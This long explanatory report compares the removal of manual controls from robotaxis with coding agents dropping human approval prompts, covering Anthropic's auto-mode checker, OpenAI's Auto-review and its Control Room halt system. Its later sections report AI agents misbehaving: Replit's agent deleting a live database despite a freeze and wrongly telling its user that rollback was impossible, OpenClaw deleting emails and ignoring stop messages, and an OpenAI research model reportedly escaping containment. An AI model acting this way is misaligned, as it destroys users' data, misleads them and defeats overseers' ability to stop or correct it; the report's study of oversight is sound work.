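Companies have a good safety reason to stop a door from opening while the car is moving, but that doesn't justify hiding the release in a parked car. Tesla's design chief, Franz von Holzhausen, said in September 2025 that the company was working on combining the electronic and manual releases in one handle. If that is feasible, the separate hidden release was a design choice rather than a safety requirement.

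Being able to open the door matters more in a car without other controls. The driver of an ordinary car can pull over before getting out, and can usually learn where the door release is because she uses the same car every day. A robotaxi passenger may be in that model for the first time. If the car stalls in a dark junction, as Waymo's did, getting out may be the only thing she can do for herself. Waymo advises passengers to stay seated with their seatbelts on when a car cannot proceed, but lets them leave if they choose.

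The problem with the doors could also arise with compromise designs for brakes. A brake pedal that folds away while the computer drives might satisfy a regulator but be useless to a passenger who doesn't know it exists. A company would need to test both whether the pedal works and whether people unfamiliar with the car can find and use it under stress.

### The crashes that never reach the record

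Crash reports contain almost no evidence of the two effects that matter most to the argument over removing controls. If a passenger prevents a crash by pressing the brake pedal, the company has no crash to report, so her intervention never appears in the federal data. If a car has no brake pedal, the data also omit any pile-up that a frightened passenger would have caused by stamping on one.

News coverage probably makes manual controls look more useful than they are, because it shows visible failures, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, but not the times a passenger would have misused a pedal if the car had one. Most reported incidents also involve Waymo, which has by far the most driverless cars on the road.

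The reports are also incomplete. Jang notes that the federal form has no question about how many people were in the car or whether any of them tried to stop it. Operators write the descriptions themselves and leave things out. Of 512 reports that listed a police agency in one field, at least 237 did not mention the police in the description. Cruise did not say in its early reports to NHTSA that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and later agreed to a consent order over the omission.

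More driving will not settle the question soon. Even if Waymo's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles were known exactly, Zoox would need to drive roughly 150 million miles to have a good chance of detecting that its own rate was 20 percent higher or lower. Its California service covered fewer than 200,000 miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace 150 million miles would take well over a century. The fleet is growing and also runs in Las Vegas, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to cover that distance within a few months.

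Even then, the two companies use different software, so a difference between their results could be unrelated to pedals. Waymo could make a cleaner comparison by running its newest robotaxi with and without the steering wheel, which is reportedly removable.

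## Who can stop the car once the pedals are gone

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed letting companies leave out the brake pedal. The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* quotes a footnote on page 9 of the proposal, in which the agency "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to make a driverless car stop, or on how the automated driving system should respond if a passenger tries. A company could therefore meet the new brake standard with no stop control for passengers, or with a button that the software can override.

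A pedal connected to the brakes lets anyone who can reach it slow the car, regardless of what the software is doing. It does not help passengers who can't reach it, such as Mike Johns, who was in the back seat when his Waymo kept driving in circles. Without a pedal, the software alone controls the brakes, and the company decides who can give it commands.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers* quotes the agency's "expectation" that passengers will have "a means to direct an ADS-operated vehicle to come to a stop", which would probably vary by manufacturer. The expectation isn't binding, so to act against a company that sold a car without any such means, NHTSA would have to treat the omission as a safety defect. Sidley reports that the agency plans to rely on its defect powers until it has performance standards for automated driving.

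Jalopnik also quotes a safety argument that NHTSA left out of its press release and official summary. In the proposal, the agency argues that a manual control "could pose as a safety risk" if a passenger misused it, deliberately or not. That risk is a good reason to prefer a button to a pedal, but not to leave both optional.

The proposal is more definite about warning passengers. It would require the brake warning light in a car without manual controls to be visible from every seat, because NHTSA tentatively concluded that passengers need it to decide whether and how to use the car. A passenger who sees the light before setting off can get out, but the proposal does not guarantee her any way to respond if it comes on at 40 mph.

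The braking test would not cover a passenger's request to stop either. Crowell & Moring explain that NHTSA would measure stopping distance from the moment the automated driving system sends the electronic command to brake. If the software took ten seconds to act on a passenger's request at 25 mph, the car would travel about 367 feet before the measurement began.

### Zoox's remote staff

NHTSA has been stricter with one company, Zoox, whose staff it made responsible for stopping the cars. Under condition 7 of the August 2025 letter allowing its demonstration rides, Zoox could operate only while a trained remote assistant was on duty who was "attentive and prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over" (NHTSA, 2025).

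Condition 10 required Zoox to configure its cars so that they could move out of the path of people and vehicles "in either automated or manual mode". Zoox also needed staff who could travel to any car and take control of it. Another condition limited remote driving to short operations such as recovering or repositioning a car. Zoox cars therefore have a manual mode for employees.

The public copy of the letter sets no minimum number of assistants. If one person had watched all 50 cars that Zoox could run at first, they could have given each car an average of 72 seconds of attention an hour. Zoox may well have had many more people on duty, but even an assistant assigned to a single car would face the difficulty of staying alert that Bainbridge described.

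None of the legible conditions gives passengers a stop control, although NHTSA blacked out condition 8. Passengers could ask an employee at the remote centre to stop the car. The permission expired on 4 August 2026, four days after Zoox's commercial exemption took effect.

Condition 7 never applied to other companies. After questioning the industry, US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA asking it to investigate remote assistance. He reported that companies differ in where their remote staff work, what qualifications those staff need and how much delay the connection may have.

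### An emergency stop or an emergency call

In 2020 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that publishes voluntary practices, recommended giving passengers some control in what they perceive as an emergency, partly to build public trust. Building trust is a commercial reason to provide an override, and the forecasting experiments support it.

According to ANSI (2020), the practice covers company-managed fleets of driverless vehicles and recommends an emergency stop "and/or" an emergency call. AVSC's director, Edward Straub, compared these features to the buttons in an elevator, which let passengers stop it or ask for help without controlling it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a stopped car, unlike a stopped elevator, can be hit from behind.

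A 2019 paper by a group with a similar name describes what an emergency stop should do. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), an interim document, recommends roughly this sequence:

1. The passenger activates the control. The car shows at once that it has registered the request, for example by slowing down or announcing the stop.
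2. The ADS looks for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic lanes.
3. If it finds none, it makes a controlled stop in its own lane and may switch on the hazard lights.
4. The car stays there until somebody such as the fleet operator authorises it to move. It may also warn passengers about traffic going past.

WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* explains that an emergency call connects the passenger to the company's fleet staff, who can direct the car to take another route or pull over. The passenger has to persuade an employee to stop the car, whereas an emergency stop lets her make that decision herself and leaves the software to choose where.

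If the data link drops, the call stops working and a remote assistant can no longer stop the car. NHTSA required Zoox to report any loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. In that time, a car travels 550 feet at 25 mph and 990 feet at 45 mph. An emergency stop button can still work if it sends its request directly to the onboard computer. But the car may then be stuck in a traffic lane, because the fleet operator cannot get it moving again until the connection returns or an employee arrives.

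NHTSA's proposed rule on on-board braking would protect the computer's ability to brake without ensuring that passengers can request braking. AVSC's practice uses "and/or", so a company can follow it by providing only the call, which doesn't work without a connection.

The 2019 paper gives examples of emergencies such as a cabin fire, violence between passengers, an earthquake and a collapsed bridge, but not a mistake by the ADS. An emergency stop still depends on the software, and may go wrong if the computer cannot detect the traffic well enough to choose a safe place to stop.

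### What other governments require

European Union law already requires a stop control for passengers. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which has allowed authorities to approve fully automated vehicles since 2022, requires manufacturers to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the car. If the car's safety concept includes a remote operator, occupants must also have a way to call that person. The stop control does not have to be a pedal. In the United States, NHTSA expects manufacturers to provide a stop control but does not require one.

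A United Nations forum adopted a wider regulation on 24 June 2026, two days before NHTSA published its brake proposal. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of checking that vehicles meet them. Under the regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, officials approve vehicles, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. Manufacturers must also make a safety case and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer that relies on a stop button to keep passengers safe would presumably have to defend that choice before selling the car.

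The UN negotiators also considered police officers and other "road safety agents". In a British paper from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the ADS "shall have strategies to detect and respond to instructions" from them, such as an order to pull over or move out of the way. The paper, a proposal rather than the adopted text, would let manufacturers meet this requirement through remote intervention or by allowing the officer to drive. A company that removes the wheel and pedals can't use the second option unless it supplies some other control.

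Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car that travels with nobody in charge to have a licensed operator, a company that must detect problems during the journey and respond to them. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. China's transport ministry issued trial guidance in 2023 that allows driverless taxis to use remote safety staff, with at least one for every three cars. Waymo had one remote employee for every 43 cars in March 2026, although their job may differ from that of the Chinese safety staff.

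California requires driverless car companies to maintain a link that lets passengers and a remote operator talk if a failure puts anyone in danger. Bonifield (2026) reports in *Now California’s cops can give tickets to driverless cars* that companies must now also move their cars out of emergency zones, and that from 1 July police could give them a notice when a car breaks traffic law. The emergency-zone rule and the notices give companies a reason to respond quickly, but neither gives officers a control for stopping the car.

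American critics of the brake proposal disagree about what responders need. AAMVA wants controls inside the car that override the automation in an emergency. TTD (2026), the transport unions' federation, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal and write enforceable driving standards first, pointing to robotaxis that had entered construction zones and emergency scenes. The unions have identified a real danger, but a pedal would do little about it, because a firefighter in the road cannot press a pedal inside an approaching car. She needs the software to obey her signals or a way to stop the car from outside.

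### The passenger who should not be in charge

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, explains in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle* (2022) why it is hard to write a rule for how much authority a car should give a passenger who may be a child, drunk or otherwise incapable of a mature decision. An eight-year-old who does not want to go to school should not be able to get out in the middle of a highway. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand a stop when the car is heading into floodwater, or to get a younger sibling out of a smoke-filled cabin.

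A minimum age would protect the first child but could trap the second. For Zoox's demonstration rides, NHTSA banned children under eight and required an adult to accompany anyone under 18. These rules were sensible for a trial, but they would exclude many of the teenagers who could benefit from a robotaxi because they cannot drive. The rules also did not address adults who are drunk or mistaken.

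Koopman considers disabling the override for drunk passengers, or banning them from cars that have one. Disabling it would prevent a drunk passenger from stopping the car when there really is a fire, and a ban would exclude some of the people who most need somebody else to drive. Requiring a qualified driver on board with manual controls would ensure that someone competent could take over, but would remove much of the point of a driverless car.

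Companies might ask remote staff to judge each request instead. An employee could calm a frightened passenger or recognise a child's prank, and would catch some mistakes before they caused a crash. Koopman objects that such staff are expensive and that passengers might wait too long, especially during a natural disaster, when many cars need help at once. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut, three years after Koopman wrote this, supports the objection.

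The case against giving passengers full authority is also strong. Someone might stop a car to block traffic on purpose, or get out on a bridge with no pavement. The 2019 paper suggests warning labels, careful placement and controls that need two separate motions. These measures would deter a bored child, but they could also slow a frightened adult or make the controls unusable for someone with limited use of her hands. The paper recommends that developers consider accessibility, but leaves open whether a passenger should be able to cancel a stop once it has begun.

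A reasonable compromise would let any passenger request a stop, but not open the doors while the car is moving. The software could choose where to stop but could not reject the request, and if it found no safe place within a few seconds, the car would stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane would sometimes be dangerous on a fast road, so the time limit might need to depend on the car's speed. Nobody has published the data on passenger stops needed to set that limit well.

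NHTSA might reasonably say that it is waiting for such data before setting a design standard, since a premature one could lock every company into a bad design. It could still require companies to provide some means of stopping the car without specifying the design, as the EU has done. Koopman argues that failing to set a consistent policy "is also a policy choice". For now, NHTSA has in effect let each manufacturer decide whether and how to provide a means of stopping.

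### What replaces the pedal

A brake pedal does several jobs at once, and the substitutes have very different legal standing.

| What the pedal allows | Substitute | Status in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the brakes from inside the car | An on-board system commands them | NHTSA has proposed to require it | Crowell & Moring |
| A passenger's decision to stop | Emergency stop | Voluntary, though the EU requires a stop request | ANSI |
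| Stopping with somebody else's help | Emergency call | Voluntary under the industry practice, but California requires a two-way link | WardsAuto |
| A responder's control of the car at the scene | Company staff move it | California requires companies to clear emergency zones | Bonifield |
| Choosing how hard to brake | None | No requirement | None |
| Braking when the driving software has failed | No substitute under the passenger's control | No requirement | None |

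Losing the choice of how hard to brake may not matter much, since drivers in the experiments sometimes braked too sharply. The last row matters more, because a fallback system may stop the car when the software fails, but only if it detects the failure. If it doesn't, a passenger who notices may have no way to intervene. A stop button with its own connection to the brakes would still work, but it could also stop the car in a bad place, bringing back some of the danger that NHTSA gives as a reason for removing the pedal.

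## AI agents: dropping the approval step

On 14 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic switched off most approval prompts by default in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. A second AI model now checks risky actions instead of the user. Before the switch, Anthropic tested how well people and the automatic check each caught dangerous commands. Robotaxi companies have not published a comparison of this kind for the brake pedal.

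### Where the prompt sits

An agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program around the model decides whether the action needs permission and, if it does, shows the user an approval prompt. Once the user agrees, the program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or needs to ask the user a question.

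Suppose a user asks an agent to sort 400 downloaded files by year and remove the duplicates. With prompts on, the session might go like this:

1. The agent lists the files. Most agents do this without asking, because reading a list changes nothing.
2. It asks to create a folder for each year, and the user allows it.
3. It asks to move 300 files into those folders, and she allows that too.
4. It asks to delete 35 files that look like duplicates. Two are old tax returns that share a name with newer ones but have different contents. If she notices, she can refuse.

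With approval prompts off, the agent might finish in a minute, and she would discover that the tax returns were gone when she next needed them. Files deleted by a typed command usually skip the trash, so she may not be able to get them back.

An approval prompt helps only if it tells the user enough to decide. It may show a command without naming the files it would affect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds uninformative prompts in 31 of them. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script with a routine name, and approving the request authorised whatever code the script contained. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

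### What replaces the question

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies mainly on a sandbox, in which the computer's operating system restricts the files and network connections the agent can use. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in a version from before August 2026, says that by default Codex can edit files and run commands in its working folder without asking, but has to ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the internet. A sandbox like this would protect the rest of the user's computer but not the tax returns, which are inside the folder. OpenAI partly addresses this by recommending a read-only mode, which asks before any edit, for folders without version control (software that keeps earlier copies of files).

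In April 2026, OpenAI added an option called Auto-review, which has a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox instead of the user. OpenAI still asks the user before Codex operates other apps on her computer.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and every typed command. The automatic check, called auto mode, began as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the August change that made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An update on 22 October extended the change to most Claude apps from the following week, with Enterprise customers to get it later.

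According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. Most other actions, including typed commands, go to a model that compares them with what the user asked for and with a list of more than twenty prohibited kinds of action. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of files, which might contain hostile instructions.

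In the folder example, the check would receive a request to remove duplicates and a command to delete 35 files, but no information that two of the files were different, so it might well approve the command. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

| Product and date | What it asks about by default | What replaces other questions | What the user can change | Source |
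|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, before August 2026 | Every file change and typed command | The user's own list of allowed commands | Turn off all prompts, or choose auto mode | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, from 14 August 2026 | Little, unless the check keeps blocking the agent | An automatic check and a list of allowed actions | Bring back the prompts, or bypass the check | Anthropic |
| Codex, before August 2026 | Edits outside the folder and internet access | A sandbox | Choose read-only mode or Auto-review, or turn off prompts and sandbox | OpenAI |

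GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, limits its coding agent differently. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent can save its work to a separate copy of a project but cannot put changes directly into the main version. They also cite a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automatic decisions they could barely inspect.

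Users can reverse a changed default, but companies have also removed options. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that on 20 August OpenAI retired a setting that prompted users before every command that could change anything, even inside the sandbox.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic and OpenAI are much more open about convenience than the robotaxi companies are in their petitions. Anthropic complained in its launch post that, with the old default, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". OpenAI staff report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

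The same OpenAI article also argues that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. But those customers chose auto mode and may already have been more productive.

Companies have a financial reason to keep the approval prompt, because asking the user costs them nothing, while automatic review requires running a second model. OpenAI warns that automatic review can add to a customer's usage. Anthropic stopped charging customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for automatic review when it announced the new default. The company must expect to benefit in some other way, most likely because customers get more from an agent they can leave running for hours.

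Both companies also give safety as a reason, mainly because of how people respond to approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users turn off every protection, allow whole categories of commands, or approve requests they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any code.

Anthropic made stronger safety claims for auto mode as the product spread. When auto mode was optional, the company presented it as safer than skipping permissions altogether and wrote that it was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. By August it claimed that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it had tested. Anthropic designed the feature to reduce interruptions, but it tested the stronger claim before changing the default, so the charge that safety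 comes afterwards is only partly right here.

### What the usage records show

Many users had stopped reviewing actions before Anthropic made the change. In June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about typed commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of continuous work), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

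Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow that they intervene more overall, because a new user can stop a bad action by refusing a prompt, while someone who has turned off prompts has to interrupt. The figures also don't show how many interruptions prevented harm and how many only corrected code style.

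Users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier account. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives, and that isn't taken as proof that it fails to check them.

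Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous.

OpenAI's figures suggest that companies can eliminate most approval requests without asking a model to judge them. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its staff's agents, 9,280 took place inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

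Unlike the records, surveys show what users think they are doing. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about permissions. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

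Developers who review code carefully may not give approval prompts the same attention. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't, so warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them read the prompts.

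Company records cannot show whether a user read a prompt or what would have happened if she had refused. They also leave out checks made outside the product, such as a colleague's review of the finished code, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own data.

Those limits affect one of Anthropic's main safety results. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. If the safety system also flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would be lower without those sessions being any safer.

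### Whether people catch a bad action

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving people and the automatic check the same dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.)

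The testers refused dangerous commands 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of prompt fatigue than the acceptance rate, because every command in the comparison was dangerous.

The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users, since they were working on someone else's project and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. People would have to be several times more careful with their own files to close the gap, but the 13.6 percent figure could still be much too low for an engineer working on her employer's database.

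An independent experiment found that people were considerably more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

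People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the assistant's overreaching actions. In a second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through as harmless and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users in that group blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions. A third group set standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40 percent, mainly because they usually chose a rule that told the assistant to ask and then approved the request.

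The prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. These differences may help explain why participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers did. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder than a dangerous command, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

The second group's result is discouraging for a popular compromise, in which a model handles routine actions and asks the user only about suspicious ones. The model identified every overreaching action, but people approved nearly half of them.

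Users who give up approving actions can still review the finished work, but they can miss faults and may become less careful with experience. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. The participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail, but often missed hidden ones while feeling confident in their checks. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that as reviewers in public software projects gained experience, their approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent and they put less effort into comments. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. Better agents could explain part of the rise, but Yu and colleagues think habit and workload fit the pattern better.

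### A thousand actions, five of them harmful

The table shows a hypothetical agent that proposes 1,000 actions, five of which are harmful. It uses the rates from the experiments and an invented rate for an exceptionally careful user. The 17 percent miss rate comes from Anthropic's earlier test of its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| Who decides | Share of harmful actions stopped | Stopped, out of 5 | Carried out, out of 5 |
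|---|---|---|---|
| A tired user, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| The average tester in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 0.68 | 4.32 |
| Users who approved every action in Yan's study | 59.6% | 2.98 | 2.02 |
| An automatic check that misses 17% | 83% | 4.15 | 0.85 |
| An automatic check that misses 11% | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 |
| An exceptionally careful user (invented) | 95% | 4.75 | 0.25 |

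A user would have to stop more than 83 percent of harmful actions to outperform even the weaker check. She would also have to answer 1,000 prompts, which would take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. In Anthropic's test on ordinary traffic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, or about four in this example.

The example also shows why the 97 percent acceptance rate is hard to interpret. A perfect user would accept 99.5 percent of these actions and a user who never read anything would accept all of them, so their records would look almost identical. Someone who accepted 97 percent would refuse 30 actions, and at least 25 of those would be harmless.

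The check's 17 percent miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7 percent of artificial cases of the same general kind, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Five harmful actions may also differ in severity, and a check that stopped four minor ones but let through the deletion of a company's database would be worse than the table suggests.

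### What a person may know that the check does not

The companies argue that a prompt nearly everyone accepts gives little protection and creates a false sense of security. In its February report, Anthropic opposed laws that would require people to approve every action, saying they would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding such laws, but the experiment with the testers supports its position.

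The best argument for keeping the approval step is that a person may catch what the automated check misses. This happened only rarely in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 89 percent for the check alone.

That small gain may underestimate what an attentive user could add, because the testers judged commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted. Many real errors depend on what the user meant, which she knows but the check has to infer. When Anthropic examined the actions its check had wrongly allowed, it found that in most cases the check had identified the danger but mistakenly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a set of code changes without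 meaning that it could overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the new default applies to all users, however careful they are, unless they or their administrator had already set a different one.

A company could keep the check and also ask users about the few actions they are best placed to judge. In the folder example, it could let the agent create folders and move files freely, but have it ask one question before deleting anything: "Permanently delete 35 files? Two differ from the copies you are keeping." People may take such a question seriously, since 76.6 percent of practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.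 Yan's results suggest some would still click yes. When the simulated assistant asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 16 of the 44 people in the group with automatic review allowed it.

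## AI agents: failures, stop controls and the comparison with cars

Losing an approval prompt matters less if the user can stop the agent or undo what it did. In two well-known failures, users had trouble doing either, though some of the controls they needed may already have existed.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent also had directions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). It still deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

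The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page mentions repeated instructions not to make changes, but no lock on the database. A lock would have blocked the deletion even if the model ignored its instructions.

Lemkin then wanted his data back, and the agent's answer was that a rollback was impossible. This was wrong. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback function that restores an earlier version of an app, including its database. Lemkin tried it despite the agent's advice and recovered the data, according to Vanlightly, a software blogger. (Some accounts say he lost weeks of work, which is hard to square with the recovery, or with his own post that put the project on its ninth day.)

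The rollback control worked, but Lemkin might never have used it because he relied on what the agent told him about it. Tesla's rear door releases could also go unused because they are hidden. Replit could avoid the problem by showing the rollback button whenever the agent changes a database, so users don't have to rely on the agent's description of the product.

Replit's chief executive apologised. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists the fixes as database separation and "rollback safety". Separation presumably means the agent works on a development copy and cannot reach the live data. That is a stronger safeguard than the freeze Lemkin asked for, and it is barely less convenient for the user, because the agent can still work without asking. This is the clearest case here of a failure leading a company to add a control.

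### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, to manage her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It did this well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox in February 2026, it deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports.

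Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (quoted in Willison, 2026). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

Her approval step had existed only as a sentence in the conversation. An agent program can enforce approval more reliably by blocking a deletion until the user clicks a button, as Claude Code did when its prompts were on. Compaction cannot remove that step because it is not part of the conversation.

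Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshots show three orders sent between 6:01 and 6:03 pm. The first was "Do not do that", the second began with "Stop", and the third was "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, ended all the processes on the machine.

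OpenClaw may have had a working stop command. PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue on X saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. If so, two of her messages failed because they contained other words as well as "stop". Pressing a button is much easier for a frightened user than guessing the exact wording of a command.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident after weeks of good results. Most users know less about AI than she does, so a product that depends on them to avoid that mistake will probably fail for some of them too.

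The evidence for both cases comes mainly from the users' posts, although their screenshots support them. The agents' explanations are much weaker evidence. Lemkin's agent produced a message describing a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and Yue's produced a promise that it wouldn't happen again, but a language model can generate an apology without any record of why it acted, and the promise does not prevent another deletion.

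### How many agents document a stop control

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The summary figures do not place the remaining six in either group.

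Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so these figures reflect only what companies have published. An agent without a documented stop may still have one, and a documented stop may fail when the user needs it. The researchers asked every company for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

A stop control can also be too broad. On some business platforms, a customer can stop one misbehaving agent only by stopping them all or withdrawing the whole deployment. If forty agents are handling orders and one starts sending wrong refunds, the manager may hesitate to stop it because that would also stop the other thirty-nine.

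Someone also has to be watching an agent to stop it. A business agent may start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved in the task. HubSpot requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Staufer and colleagues found that users of the browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity Comet could not easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result. By contrast, five agents offered a "watch mode" in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen.

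### OpenAI's central halt system

AI companies also need stop controls for their own use. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026 and that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

In November OpenAI announced a central system that can halt any of its frontier research jobs. The timing suggests that the September failure had something to do with it, although OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a more general reason, that the risks grow as models become more powerful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how it works:

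1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If they find a problem, they can alert staff or halt the job directly.
2. To halt it, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The job has to request each new piece of output from the servers that run the model. At its next request, the servers check whether it still has permission, and refuse.

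A halt takes up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of the permissions, which may be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the servers refuse every request, which stops the research until Control Room is working again.

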